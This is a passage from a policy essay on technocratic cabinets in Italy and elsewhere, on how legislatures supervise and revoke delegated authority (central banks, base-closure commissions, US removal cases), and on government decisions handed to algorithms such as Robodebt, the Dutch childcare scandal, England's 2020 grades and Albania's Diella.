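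But much of the rise of Meloni's party came before Draghi took office, when it was already polling at 16% or 17%. The right as a whole did not grow under Draghi either. *Italy's Hard Truths* (2023) reports that Meloni's coalition won just under 44%, while the same three main parties had won about 49% in the 2019 European election. Right-wing voters had moved to Meloni from the League, which joined Draghi's government and ended up with 9%. The Democratic Party, one of Draghi's most loyal supporters, won 19%, the same as in 2018. Staying out of Draghi's coalition probably helped Meloni beat her rivals on the right, but it did not create a right-wing majority.

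### Technocrats and turnout

Dissatisfied voters can also stay at home. In *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation*, Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta (2025) examined 371 general elections in 20 West European countries between the end of the Second World War and 2022. They tested whether turnout was related to the share of ministries that technocrats held in the last cabinet before each election, controlling for compulsory voting, the electoral system, economic growth, corruption, European rescue programmes and other factors.

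Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower after a fully technocratic cabinet than after a cabinet without technocrats. When Angelucci and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other times, the gap was 2.7 points, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from under half a point to about 5 points. They found no detectable link between technocratic cabinets and turnout in the first decades after the Second World War. The link appeared in the late 1980s and was strongest after the 2008 financial crisis.

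The study's explanation is that people vote to influence policy, and see less point in voting when the ministers who make policy do not depend on their votes. Parties make this worse if they use technocrats to avoid responsibility, because voters then find it harder to know whom to punish. The explanation is plausible, but the study has no data on individuals, so it cannot show that the people who stopped voting did so for this reason.

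The timing of technocratic appointments is also a problem for the study. Parties tend to turn to technocrats after scandals and recessions, which may discourage people from voting no matter who governs. Angelucci and colleagues control for the previous year's growth and the country's general level of corruption, but not for unemployment or the particular scandal that brought a government down. Few of the cabinets were close to fully technocratic, so the 3.4-point figure rests on a small number of extreme cases.

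Even if the estimate is right, technocrats account for only a small part of the decline in voting. They held about 7% of ministries on average, which would lower turnout by a quarter of a point. In the same model, turnout falls by about 2 points every decade for other reasons. In Italy, turnout fell from 80.5% in 2008 to 75.2% in 2013, after Monti's fully technocratic cabinet, which by this estimate could account for more than half of the drop. Turnout fell again from 72.9% in 2018 to 63.9% in 2022, after Draghi's cabinet. His ministers were mostly party politicians, so by the same calculation the technocrats among them would account for little more than 1 of those 9 points.

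### Expert rule, austerity or a missing opposition

There are at least three possible explanations for the backlash against these governments. People may resent being governed by experts they did not elect. The European Policy Centre's *Italy's technocratic anomaly* warns that calling in technocrats undermines the pact between rulers and ruled and may feed populist resentment. People may instead have objected to austerity, in which case they would have punished any government that imposed it. Or, because the main parties all supported the same cabinet, angry voters may have had only outsiders to vote for.

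These explanations are hard to separate in Greece in 2012 or Italy in 2013, because all three conditions were present. Other elections had only one or two of them.

| Election | Unelected prime minister beforehand | Deep, immediate cuts | Main rival parties shared responsibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1996 | Yes | No, pension cuts came slowly | No | The centre-left, which had supported Dini, won |
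| Ireland, 2011 | No | Yes | No | Fianna Fáil fell from 42% to 17% |
| Spain, 2011 | No | Yes | No | Socialists fell from 44% to 29% |
| Greece, May 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes, together | Two main parties fell from 77% to 32% |
| Italy, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes, together | Two main parties fell from 71% to 47% |
| Spain, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes, one after the other | Two main parties fell from 73% to 51% |
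| Italy, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes, except Brothers of Italy | Brothers of Italy rose from 4% to 26% |

Austerity was enough to make a governing party lose heavily even without a technocrat in charge, as happened to Fianna Fáil in Ireland and the Socialists in Spain. But voters in both countries could turn to an established opposition. In Ireland most of the lost votes went to Fine Gael, Labour and other established parties, and in Spain the People's Party won a majority.

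By 2015 the People's Party had made cuts of its own, and a third of Spanish voters chose Podemos or Ciudadanos, two parties that had never sat in the national parliament. Corruption scandals contributed, but the result still looks much like Italy's in 2013, even though Spain had never had an unelected prime minister. Outsider parties seem to do well when all the established parties share the blame for hardship, whether they govern together under a technocrat or take turns in office.

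The two Italian elections that did not follow deep cuts are evidence against the first explanation. The parties that supported Dini won in 1996, and he became foreign minister in the new government. In 2022 Meloni's party, the main one outside Draghi's coalition, won while Draghi was still fairly popular. Polls suggest that some of her voters approved of him, at least at the start of his government. Research on Italian voters between 2019 and 2022 suggests that they rewarded or punished parties according to their own opinion of Draghi's government. This supports Pastorella's claim that voters under a technocrat can still hold parties responsible.

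Voters had also been turning against party governments for years. *Radical Right Surge in a Deinstitutionalised Party System* describes Italians as increasingly disillusioned with parties and their performance in office, and therefore ready to switch to protest and opposition parties. They had already voted out governing coalitions led by party politicians in 2001, 2006 and 2008.

Political scientists also disagree about why Europeans became less satisfied with democracy between 2008 and 2014, especially in Southern Europe. Some argue that people in the countries that took rescue loans learned that their votes could no longer change economic policy. Satisfaction did fall further in those countries than in the rest of the euro area, but Daniel Devine concludes that the state of the economy was the more likely cause. A survey in Portugal offers some support for his view. It was under way when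 officials announced an intervention in the Portuguese economy, and people interviewed after the announcement expressed less support for the political system and were more pessimistic about the economy. In Italy, by contrast, people became more satisfied with democracy when experts took over, before anyone had told them what the cuts would be.

Austerity therefore best explains why these governments lost support, and the lack of an established opposition best explains who gained. The evidence that voters object to expert rule itself is weaker, and consists mainly of a modest and uncertain effect on turnout. But technocrats are partly responsible for the missing opposition. Parties often appoint them so that rivals can share the blame, and an expert government in a crisis therefore tends to remove the alternative that voters would otherwise have chosen.

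### Populists and technocrats against party government

In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) argues that populists and technocrats, though hostile to each other, both assume that society has a single general interest that can be found without parties. A populist leader claims to find it in the will of the people, and an expert claims to find it through reason and evidence. Under party government, by contrast, society is understood as groups with conflicting interests, and the parties that represent them make policy by reaching agreement.

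A dispute over the pension age illustrates the difference. One party may defend workers close to retirement while another defends younger taxpayers, and they settle on a higher age with exemptions. A populist sees this as a deal between elites at the people's expense, while a technocrat sees it as a distortion of the correct answer, which actuaries could have calculated. Both think the bargain corrupts policy, but in party government the bargain makes the policy acceptable to people who wanted something else.

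Populists promise to respond to what voters want now, while technocrats ask voters to trust them to act responsibly on their behalf, even against their present wishes. Voters must give this trust even though only other experts are really qualified to judge the technocrats' work. Both populists and technocrats leave little room for a legitimate opposition, because they see little reason to listen to people who, in their view, oppose the general interest.

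Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that populism and technocracy, though opposites in some respects, are also complementary because both begin from a criticism of party democracy. If so, one political movement could draw on both, as the Five Star Movement did. It rose by attacking Monti and the established parties, and in 2018 it formed a government under Giuseppe Conte, a law professor with no political experience. Three years later it joined Draghi's government. Pilet and colleagues found that cabinets with more populist parties also contain more technocrats, which fits this account. So does the survey evidence that support for experts is strongest among people who distrust politics.

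Caramani describes two ideals that real governments may not match. Monti came close to one when he refused to negotiate his pension reform with the unions, whereas Dini bargained with them over who would lose what, much as a party politician would have.

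## How delegated authority is supervised, overruled and taken back

Monti lost the trust of most Italians within four months but stayed in office for another nine. Losing public support gets an unelected decision-maker removed only if elected politicians have both the power to act and a reason to use it. That power takes several forms, and one way to judge how much control each gives politicians is to ask what happens when they do nothing.

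| Form of control | Case | How to stop a decision | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate and fixed terms | US Federal Reserve | Pass a new law | The decision stands |
| Duty to explain | Bank of England | Explanations alone stop nothing | The decision stands |
| Judicial review | European Central Bank | Sue and persuade the judges | The decision stands |
| Whole package or nothing | US military base closures | Reject the entire list | The bases close |
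| Confidence vote | Monti and Draghi | Withdraw the majority | The cabinet stays, but its bills still need votes |

### Mandates, explanations and courts

Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to aim for maximum employment and stable prices, and lets the bank decide how. The president appoints the bank's seven governors, subject to Senate confirmation, and may remove them only "for cause". Governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can count on filling only two of the seven seats. Congress can change these rules with an ordinary law, but it has no simpler way to overturn an interest rate decision.

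Central banks usually have to explain themselves as well. If British inflation strays more than one percentage point from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the bank will do. Governors also answer questions from a committee of MPs. This makes mistakes harder to hide, but the only penalty is embarrassment, and the governor kept his job when inflation passed 11% in 2022. In extreme economic circumstances the government can give the bank orders on monetary policy, though it has never done so. Such orders lapse after 28 days unless parliament approves them.

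Courts can require an unelected body to justify a policy without overturning it. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank had not shown that it had weighed the side effects of its bond purchases, for example on savers and house prices. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed this within three months. The European Central Bank released internal documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. Even this limited intervention was controversial, because the European Union's own court had upheld the programme in 2018.

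### A list that Congress could only take or leave

Members of the US Congress may agree that the armed forces have too many bases, but each defends the one in their own district. Suppose closing ten bases would save each of 100 districts 10, while the ten districts with the bases would lose 30 each. Ninety districts gain, so the full list should pass easily. But if members can amend the list, each of the ten will try to remove their own base, and colleagues may agree in return for help with their own projects, until no bases are left on the list. The Pentagon closed no major base in the decade after 1977, when Congress made closures harder.

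A 1990 law got around this by limiting what everyone could do:

1. The defence secretary publishes selection criteria and then a list of bases to close.
2. An independent commission holds hearings, visits bases and can change the list.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and may send it back to the commission once.
4. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list and cannot amend it. If it does nothing, the closures go ahead.

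The president could also veto a rejection, so in practice opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Congress never rejected a list. In 2005 the commission kept open the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, which the Pentagon had wanted to close, and the House then voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the final list. Opponents could not block closures through the courts either. Senator Arlen Specter sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1994.

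The procedure kept members of Congress from protecting their own districts, but also from correcting a bad item. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the 2005 round cost $35 billion to carry out instead of the expected $21 billion. It estimated the savings over 20 years at about $10 billion, less than a third of the forecast.

The base-closure commission's authority ended with each round, and in the 2010s Congress turned down the Pentagon's requests for another round. Members of Congress had therefore given up control for a few months at a time, and they had done so before they knew which bases would be on the list.

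### How Monti and Draghi lost office

An Italian cabinet needs the confidence of both chambers of parliament. On 6 December 2012 Berlusconi's party abstained in two confidence votes. Monti won both, but the next day the party's secretary, Angelino Alfano, told parliament that the party considered the government's work finished. Monti told the president that he would resign once parliament had passed the budget, and he resigned on 21 December.

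Draghi's government fell in a similar way. On 14 July 2022 the Five Star Movement boycotted a confidence vote on a package of aid for households. Draghi won comfortably but offered to resign, because he had said he would not govern without the party. The president sent him back to parliament. Six days later Draghi asked the parties to renew their agreement, but the League and Forza Italia joined Five Star in boycotting the confidence vote that followed. He won by 95 to 38 in a chamber of more than 300 and resigned the next day.

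Neither man lost a confidence vote. The parties only had to stop supporting the government, because a prime minister with no party of his own has no dependable votes. An expert cabinet is therefore easier to remove than most party governments, and far easier to remove than the head of an independent agency.

### Pastorella's defence of technocratic cabinets

This power of removal is central to Pastorella's argument that technocratic cabinets are no less democratic than party governments on most counts. She argues that national constitutions allow such cabinets, and that foreign lenders did not simply impose them, because other countries under the same pressure kept party governments. She answers the complaint that experts shut down debate by arguing that ministers who face no election may deliberate better, and that they have to justify themselves more because they cannot rely on party loyalty.

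Her strongest constitutional example is Greece, where the president must ask the head of a top court to form a cabinet if every other attempt fails. But that cabinet's job is to hold an election, so the example supports caretaker governments, not governments like Monti's. Monti's heavy reliance on confidence votes also fits badly with her point about debate. She concedes that technocrats have policy preferences and can reasonably be expected to admit it.

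Pastorella accepts that technocratic cabinets answer to outside institutions as well as to voters, act in haste, and blur the differences between parties. But she argues that party governments increasingly do the same and conceal it better, so technocratic cabinets are a symptom of weak parties rather than the cause.

A critic can reply that parliament's power to bring down the cabinet is worth little when members believe that using it would cause a default within weeks. Telos' *Can Technocratic Government be Democratic?* describes countries close to default as making a "pact with the devil", in which they give up control of national policy in return for a rescue. According to the article, a country may still legitimately give up some participation for a short time if it gets good policy in return. It describes Italy as a country that might manage this, and Greece as one that had so far got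 neither participation nor good results.

The timing of Monti's fall gives the reply some support. Berlusconi's party withdrew its backing only after Italy's bond spread had fallen well below its level when Monti took office. But an election was due within months, and the party may simply have been preparing for it.

Fear of default also constrained parliaments under elected prime ministers, including the Greek parliament that narrowly passed Samaras's cuts in November 2012. The reply therefore applies to any government on the edge of default, and Pastorella's comparison still holds. But parliament's veto matters more under a technocrat, who may never stand for election. Voters can punish an elected prime minister at the next election even if parliament was too frightened to act. Her defence is more convincing for Draghi, whom the parties could drop without risking immediate default, than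 for Monti in his first winter.

### Tucker's tests for an independent agency

Agencies are harder to remove, so the decision to create one needs more care. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed rules for it in *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker would insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The legislature can state the goal clearly enough for others to check whether the agency is meeting it.
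2. Public preferences about the goal are fairly stable, and the goal concerns a serious social harm.
3. Politicians would have real difficulty sticking to the policy themselves.
4. The agency's tools are likely to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge its use of them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gets what, or shift political power.
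6. Committees of the legislature can oversee both the agency's performance and whether the whole arrangement still works.
7. The post brings enough public esteem that its holders want to be seen to do it well.

Expertise alone never meets these tests. If politicians could handle a technical task consistently, it belongs in an ordinary department, with experts advising the minister. Tucker also wants the law to settle in advance who decides and by what procedure, what the agency must publish, and what happens when an emergency pushes it to the limit of its powers.

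The fifth test is the hardest to apply. Interest rates and bond purchases affect who gets what, so a central bank passes only if those effects don't count as "big", and reasonable people disagree about that. The legislature also has to judge its own decision to delegate, and it may want someone else to take the blame. The first test is easier to apply, and it would exclude many existing bodies. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has a mandate to prevent "unfair methods of competition", so the commissioners decide much of what the goal is.

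### A Medicare board with no members

In 2010 Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to control spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The case for it was that Congress had trouble keeping its own commitments to limit spending. An earlier law had scheduled automatic cuts to doctors' fees, and between 2003 and 2014 Congress passed 17 temporary measures to stop them.

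The board was to have 15 members. If forecasts showed spending per patient growing faster than a set target, the board would propose cuts, which would take effect unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere or three fifths of the Senate voted to waive that requirement. The law barred the board from rationing care, raising premiums or reducing benefits, so it could mainly cut payments to hospitals, doctors and drug companies.

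Those groups lobbied against the board, and opponents told older people that unelected officials would decide who got treatment. Spending growth stayed below the trigger, and no president ever nominated a member. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 for repeal, with dozens of Democrats in favour. Congress abolished the board in a budget law the following February. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that repeal would cost $17.5 billion over ten years.

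The board and the base closure commission were both designed so that experts' proposals would take effect unless Congress stopped them. But the commission dealt with one list and then closed down, whereas the board would have made choices about health care indefinitely. The board also never had a chance to build a record that anyone might want to defend.

Congress tried to protect the board in the 2010 law by including a special fast procedure for abolishing it, open only in 2017 and requiring a three-fifths vote in both chambers. A later Congress abolished the board with an ordinary law instead, which it could do because one Congress cannot stop the next from changing its statutes.

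### Presidents and the heads of agencies

The Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and its founding law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic appointees, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* held that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled a unanimous decision from 1935.

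The majority reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters, and that officials who use that power must answer to the president. In its view, an official whom the president cannot dismiss breaks this chain of accountability. The three dissenters replied that the constitution has no clause on removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

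The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of agencies without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trump had also dismissed members of the boards that oversee labour relations and consumer product safety, according to Sherman's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

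The ruling moved control to the president, not back to the Congress that had delegated the power. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad authority without their independence. Congress can still reclaim that authority by law. But Gorsuch expected presidents to veto any such bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

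The Congressional Research Service lists milder remedies, such as forbidding an agency to act without a minimum number of members present. The Senate could then block an agency by refusing to confirm nominees. But the rule can also stop an agency from acting when Congress wants it to keep working. The National Labor Relations Board, which already had such a rule, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed a member.

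On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court made an exception for the central bank. In August 2025, Trump had become the first president to try to remove a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook. He alleged that in 2021, before joining the bank, she had named two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. Cook denies fraud, and her lawyers have called it an inadvertent error. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

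The majority held that courts can review whether a president has cause to dismiss a governor, and that Cook should have had notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It did not fully define "cause", but it required a substantial threshold that takes into account how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It reasoned that if any past misstep could justify dismissal, governors would be aware of that risk when voting on interest rates, and a president would need to dismiss only one to influence the rest.

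The majority based the exception on history, comparing the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept out of presidents' control. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the general rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The criticism is fair. Tucker's tests concern what an agency does and whether politicians could do it credibly, while the Court considered whether it resembles something from the 1790s. A new American agency could therefore pass all of Tucker's tests and still lack a historical precedent.

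Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* calls the decision narrow in law but mostly favourable to the central bank in practice. The decision did not end the dispute, and in October 2026 Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to examine the allegations against Cook (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). In early November lawyers for both sides asked a judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook*, 2026).

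Cook's lawyers announced on 17 November that she would not take part in the hearing, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made. The committee has warned that it may count her absence against her. Cook was still a governor at the start of December. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will probably have to decide whether the allegations amount to cause, a question they avoided in June.

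Trump has consistently wanted lower interest rates, and in 2026 he appointed Kevin Warsh chairman of the Federal Reserve. That September, the Fed raised rates. A committee with 12 votes sets rates, so appointing the chairman did not give Trump control of the decision.

### How hard revocation should be

Delegating authority does not bind politicians if they can take it back without consequence. In the earlier example, the government would choose inflation of 4 and the strict central banker would choose 1. Once workers have agreed wages expecting inflation of 1, the government could reduce society's loss by 4.5 by dismissing the banker and letting inflation rise to 4. If dismissal would do the government less than 4.5 of political damage on the same scale, workers will foresee it and expect inflation of 4 from the start, so appointing the banker achieves nothing.

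Making dismissal impossible would solve that problem, but the government then couldn't overrule a banker who handled a severe shock badly. In Susanne Lohmann's model, from *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the best arrangement lets the government override the central bank but imposes a high, though limited, penalty for doing so. In ordinary years an override isn't worth the penalty, so the bank decides freely. In an extreme year an override would be worth it, so the bank moves its policy toward what the government wants, far enough that the government never has to override it.

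The British government's unused power to give the Bank of England orders is close to this design. To use it, the government would have to give an order on policy openly and defend it in parliament. An American president has no lawful way to order a change in interest rates, which may be one reason the pressure has fallen on individual governors. The Court's demand for notice, a hearing and a serious cause makes removing a governor harder, but the public dispute over a removal is still about mortgages instead of inflation.

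At the other extreme, the European Central Bank's treaty mandate makes its promise of low inflation very believable, but a large majority of Europeans could turn against the mandate and still be unable to change it.

Another solution is to set an expiry date. The First and Second Banks of the United States had 20-year charters, so each generation of politicians had to decide whether to continue. Congress let the First Bank's charter lapse in 1811. It chartered the Second Bank in 1816, after the War of 1812 had brought severe financial instability, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. The country then had no central bank until 1913. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also began with 20-year charters, but Congress removed the time limit in 1927.

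## Public decisions already handed to software and AI

Australia kept a faulty computer system running for almost three years after heavy public criticism began, while England's exam regulator gave up on another system after four days. The Australian delay came even though a government should find it easier to stop a computer system than to dismiss a central banker, since a minister can order officials to switch it off.

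Most of the systems governments have used so far made many small decisions about individuals, such as whether someone owed the state money. The older ones ran on simple formulas or statistical models, not on the language models behind today's chatbots. No government in these cases let a system decide without any possibility of review.

| Case | What the system does or did | Does a person make each decision? | Role |
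|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated welfare debts | Usually not | Decided, subject to appeal |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Picked applications for checks | Yes | Adviser |
| 2020 exam grades, England | Set grades | No | Decided, with narrow grounds for appeal |
| High school places, New York | Assigns pupils to schools | No | Decides, subject to appeal |
| Emergency cash, Togo | Chose who was poor enough to be paid | No | Decided under government rules |
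| Diella, Albania | Helps people use online services | Yes, for public contracts | No role in awarding contracts yet |
| Law drafting, United Arab Emirates | Will propose drafts | Yes | Adviser, still in development |
| Rule drafting, United States | Drafts rules and suggests which to cut | Yes | Adviser |

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated system to recover suspected welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced the idea to the Department of Human Services. The Minister for Social Services then proposed it as a budget measure.

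Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a yearly figure. The system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Some invented numbers show how this affected people with irregular work. A student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then studies for the other 13 without earning anything and claims benefits only while studying. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

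| For each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$325 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$4,225 |

The student was correctly paid A$6,500, but the system would report a debt of A$2,275. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained in The Conversation that many people on benefits have earnings that vary during the year, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

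Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. Robodebt made recipients disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years before. People could appeal to a tribunal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme carried on. Each decision cancelled one person's debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were published, so most other recipients never learned of them.

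APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, the month the Federal Court ruled against it. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not everyone had paid, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

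A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence from the royal commission helped victims' lawyers reopen the case.

The commission found that officials had ignored or hidden legal advice, and that the minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejects this. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, and in 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating six people. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, wrote in the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use. She was startled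 by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

Robodebt is much better evidence about what happens when officials stop checking than about AI, since its calculation was a division that anyone could have checked by hand. As in Flint, the people affected noticed the problem years before those in charge would admit it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal was only partly the work of an algorithm, though people often attribute it to one. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents qualified. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received no explanation of the scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority called the use of nationality discriminatory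 and unlawful, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The model only selected whom to investigate. An extremely strict reading of the law ruined families. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, officials demanded the entire benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. Many families also came under suspicion without any involvement of the model, because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency.

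Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month, but his party won the election in March 2021 and he remained prime minister.

The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each of them at least €30,000 and help with debts. It also created a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use. The scandal shows that keeping a person in charge of every decision offers little protection when the rules are cruel and the courts uphold them. The algorithm made things worse by directing those rules disproportionately at people without Dutch citizenship.

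### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the independent exams regulator, had advised trying to hold them. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instead told Ofqual to calculate grades and keep them roughly in line with earlier years.

Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The model calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from its results over the previous three years, adjusted for the current pupils' results in earlier exams. Pupils received these grades in rank order. If the model allocated three A grades to a class of 30, the pupil ranked fourth, however good, got a B.

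The model disadvantaged strong pupils at schools with weak past results. It also favoured small classes, which were more common at private schools, because it gave more weight to their teachers' predictions.

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August, and 39% were lower than their teachers had predicted. Only schools could appeal, and only on limited grounds such as wrong data. Pupils protested outside the education department, and on 17 August Ofqual agreed to give them the grades their teachers had predicted wherever those were higher.

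The replacement grades had problems too. In 2019, about 25% of A-levels were graded A or above. The model would have raised that share to nearly 28%, but the final figure was 38%. Some universities had far more qualified applicants than places. The model was more accurate than the teachers about national results, but grades are given to individual pupils, and the model could not identify which of them would have done well.

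Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". That was misleading, because the model had largely prevented grade inflation, as ministers had asked. Politicians can evidently use software to avoid blame, just as they can use technocrats. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in a 2021 review that it would have been extremely difficult to secure public confidence in any model in these circumstances.

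### School places in New York and cash in Togo

Official inquiries investigate failures, so a list drawn from them makes automated decisions look worse than they are. New York's system for assigning pupils to high schools, for example, has made binding decisions for more than twenty years, and its early results were very good.

Under the old system, some pupils received several offers and others none, and more than 30,000 a year ended up at a school they had not chosen. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth helped the city to design a replacement, which it introduced for pupils starting in 2004. Families rank up to 12 programmes. The software then repeats a simple procedure:

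1. Each pupil applies to the highest programme on their list that has not yet rejected them.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
3. The rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and a programme can drop somebody it was holding in favour of a new applicant with higher priority.
4. When no rejected pupil has any choices left to try, the provisional places become final.

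In the first year, the number of pupils sent to a school they had not listed fell to about 3,000. Part of the improvement came from letting families list 12 choices instead of five. The algorithm can't create more places at good schools, and New Yorkers still argue about which pupils should have priority. But elected politicians and their appointees set those priorities, and the software applies them consistently.

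Togo used machine learning more ambitiously, to decide who received cash aid during the pandemic. The government wanted to send money to its poorest rural residents but had no up-to-date register of them. With the charity GiveDirectly and researchers in California, it used one model to find the poorest areas from satellite images and another to estimate people's poverty from how they used their mobile phones. Residents applied by phone, and those rated poor enough received the money automatically.

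Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues tested the method against household surveys and published the results in *Nature* in 2022. It wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the other options the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. A complete register of households would have done better. The model missed roughly half of the people it was meant to reach, and people without a phone could not apply.

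This is good evidence that AI can improve a public decision, but the improvement depended on how poor the alternatives were. Togo was giving people money they would not otherwise have had, so a person whom its model wrongly rejected suffered a real loss but didn't receive a letter demanding thousands of dollars, as people in Australia did.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system named Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public contracts. Unlike the officials who award contracts, software itself cannot take bribes. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes Rama's promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

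Diella's legal position was unclear from the start. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella's "creation and functioning", and the president avoided calling the role a ministerial post, according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. Diella is not a minister by the definition used for human technocrats, because it heads no ministry and makes no decisions.

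In practice, Diella has been a chatbot that helps people get documents and use government services online, as Alfapress' *New York Times* reports. This may be useful because it removes some chances for officials to ask for bribes. But people still award public contracts. In September 2026, a publicly owned health operator declared the only bidder the winner of a dialysis contract worth about $45 million. The authorities cancelled the tender within days because of serious errors in the documents, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania Cancels $45 Million Hemodialysis Tender After Sole Bidder Was Declared Winner* (2026).

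On 17 November 2026 the Albanian government presented a new system of centralised purchasing. The public broadcaster's headline credited Diella (Kalemi 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), but Rama's speech was more modest. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the event, he said Albania was now ready to start building the electronic system. Diella was "preparing" to help with everything from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids. It would also collect each company's details from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to gather the documents themselves. According to the same account, people will still make the decisions.

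Rama also claimed that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. If those figures are right, Albania made most of its progress through ordinary reform, before any AI system had evaluated a bid.

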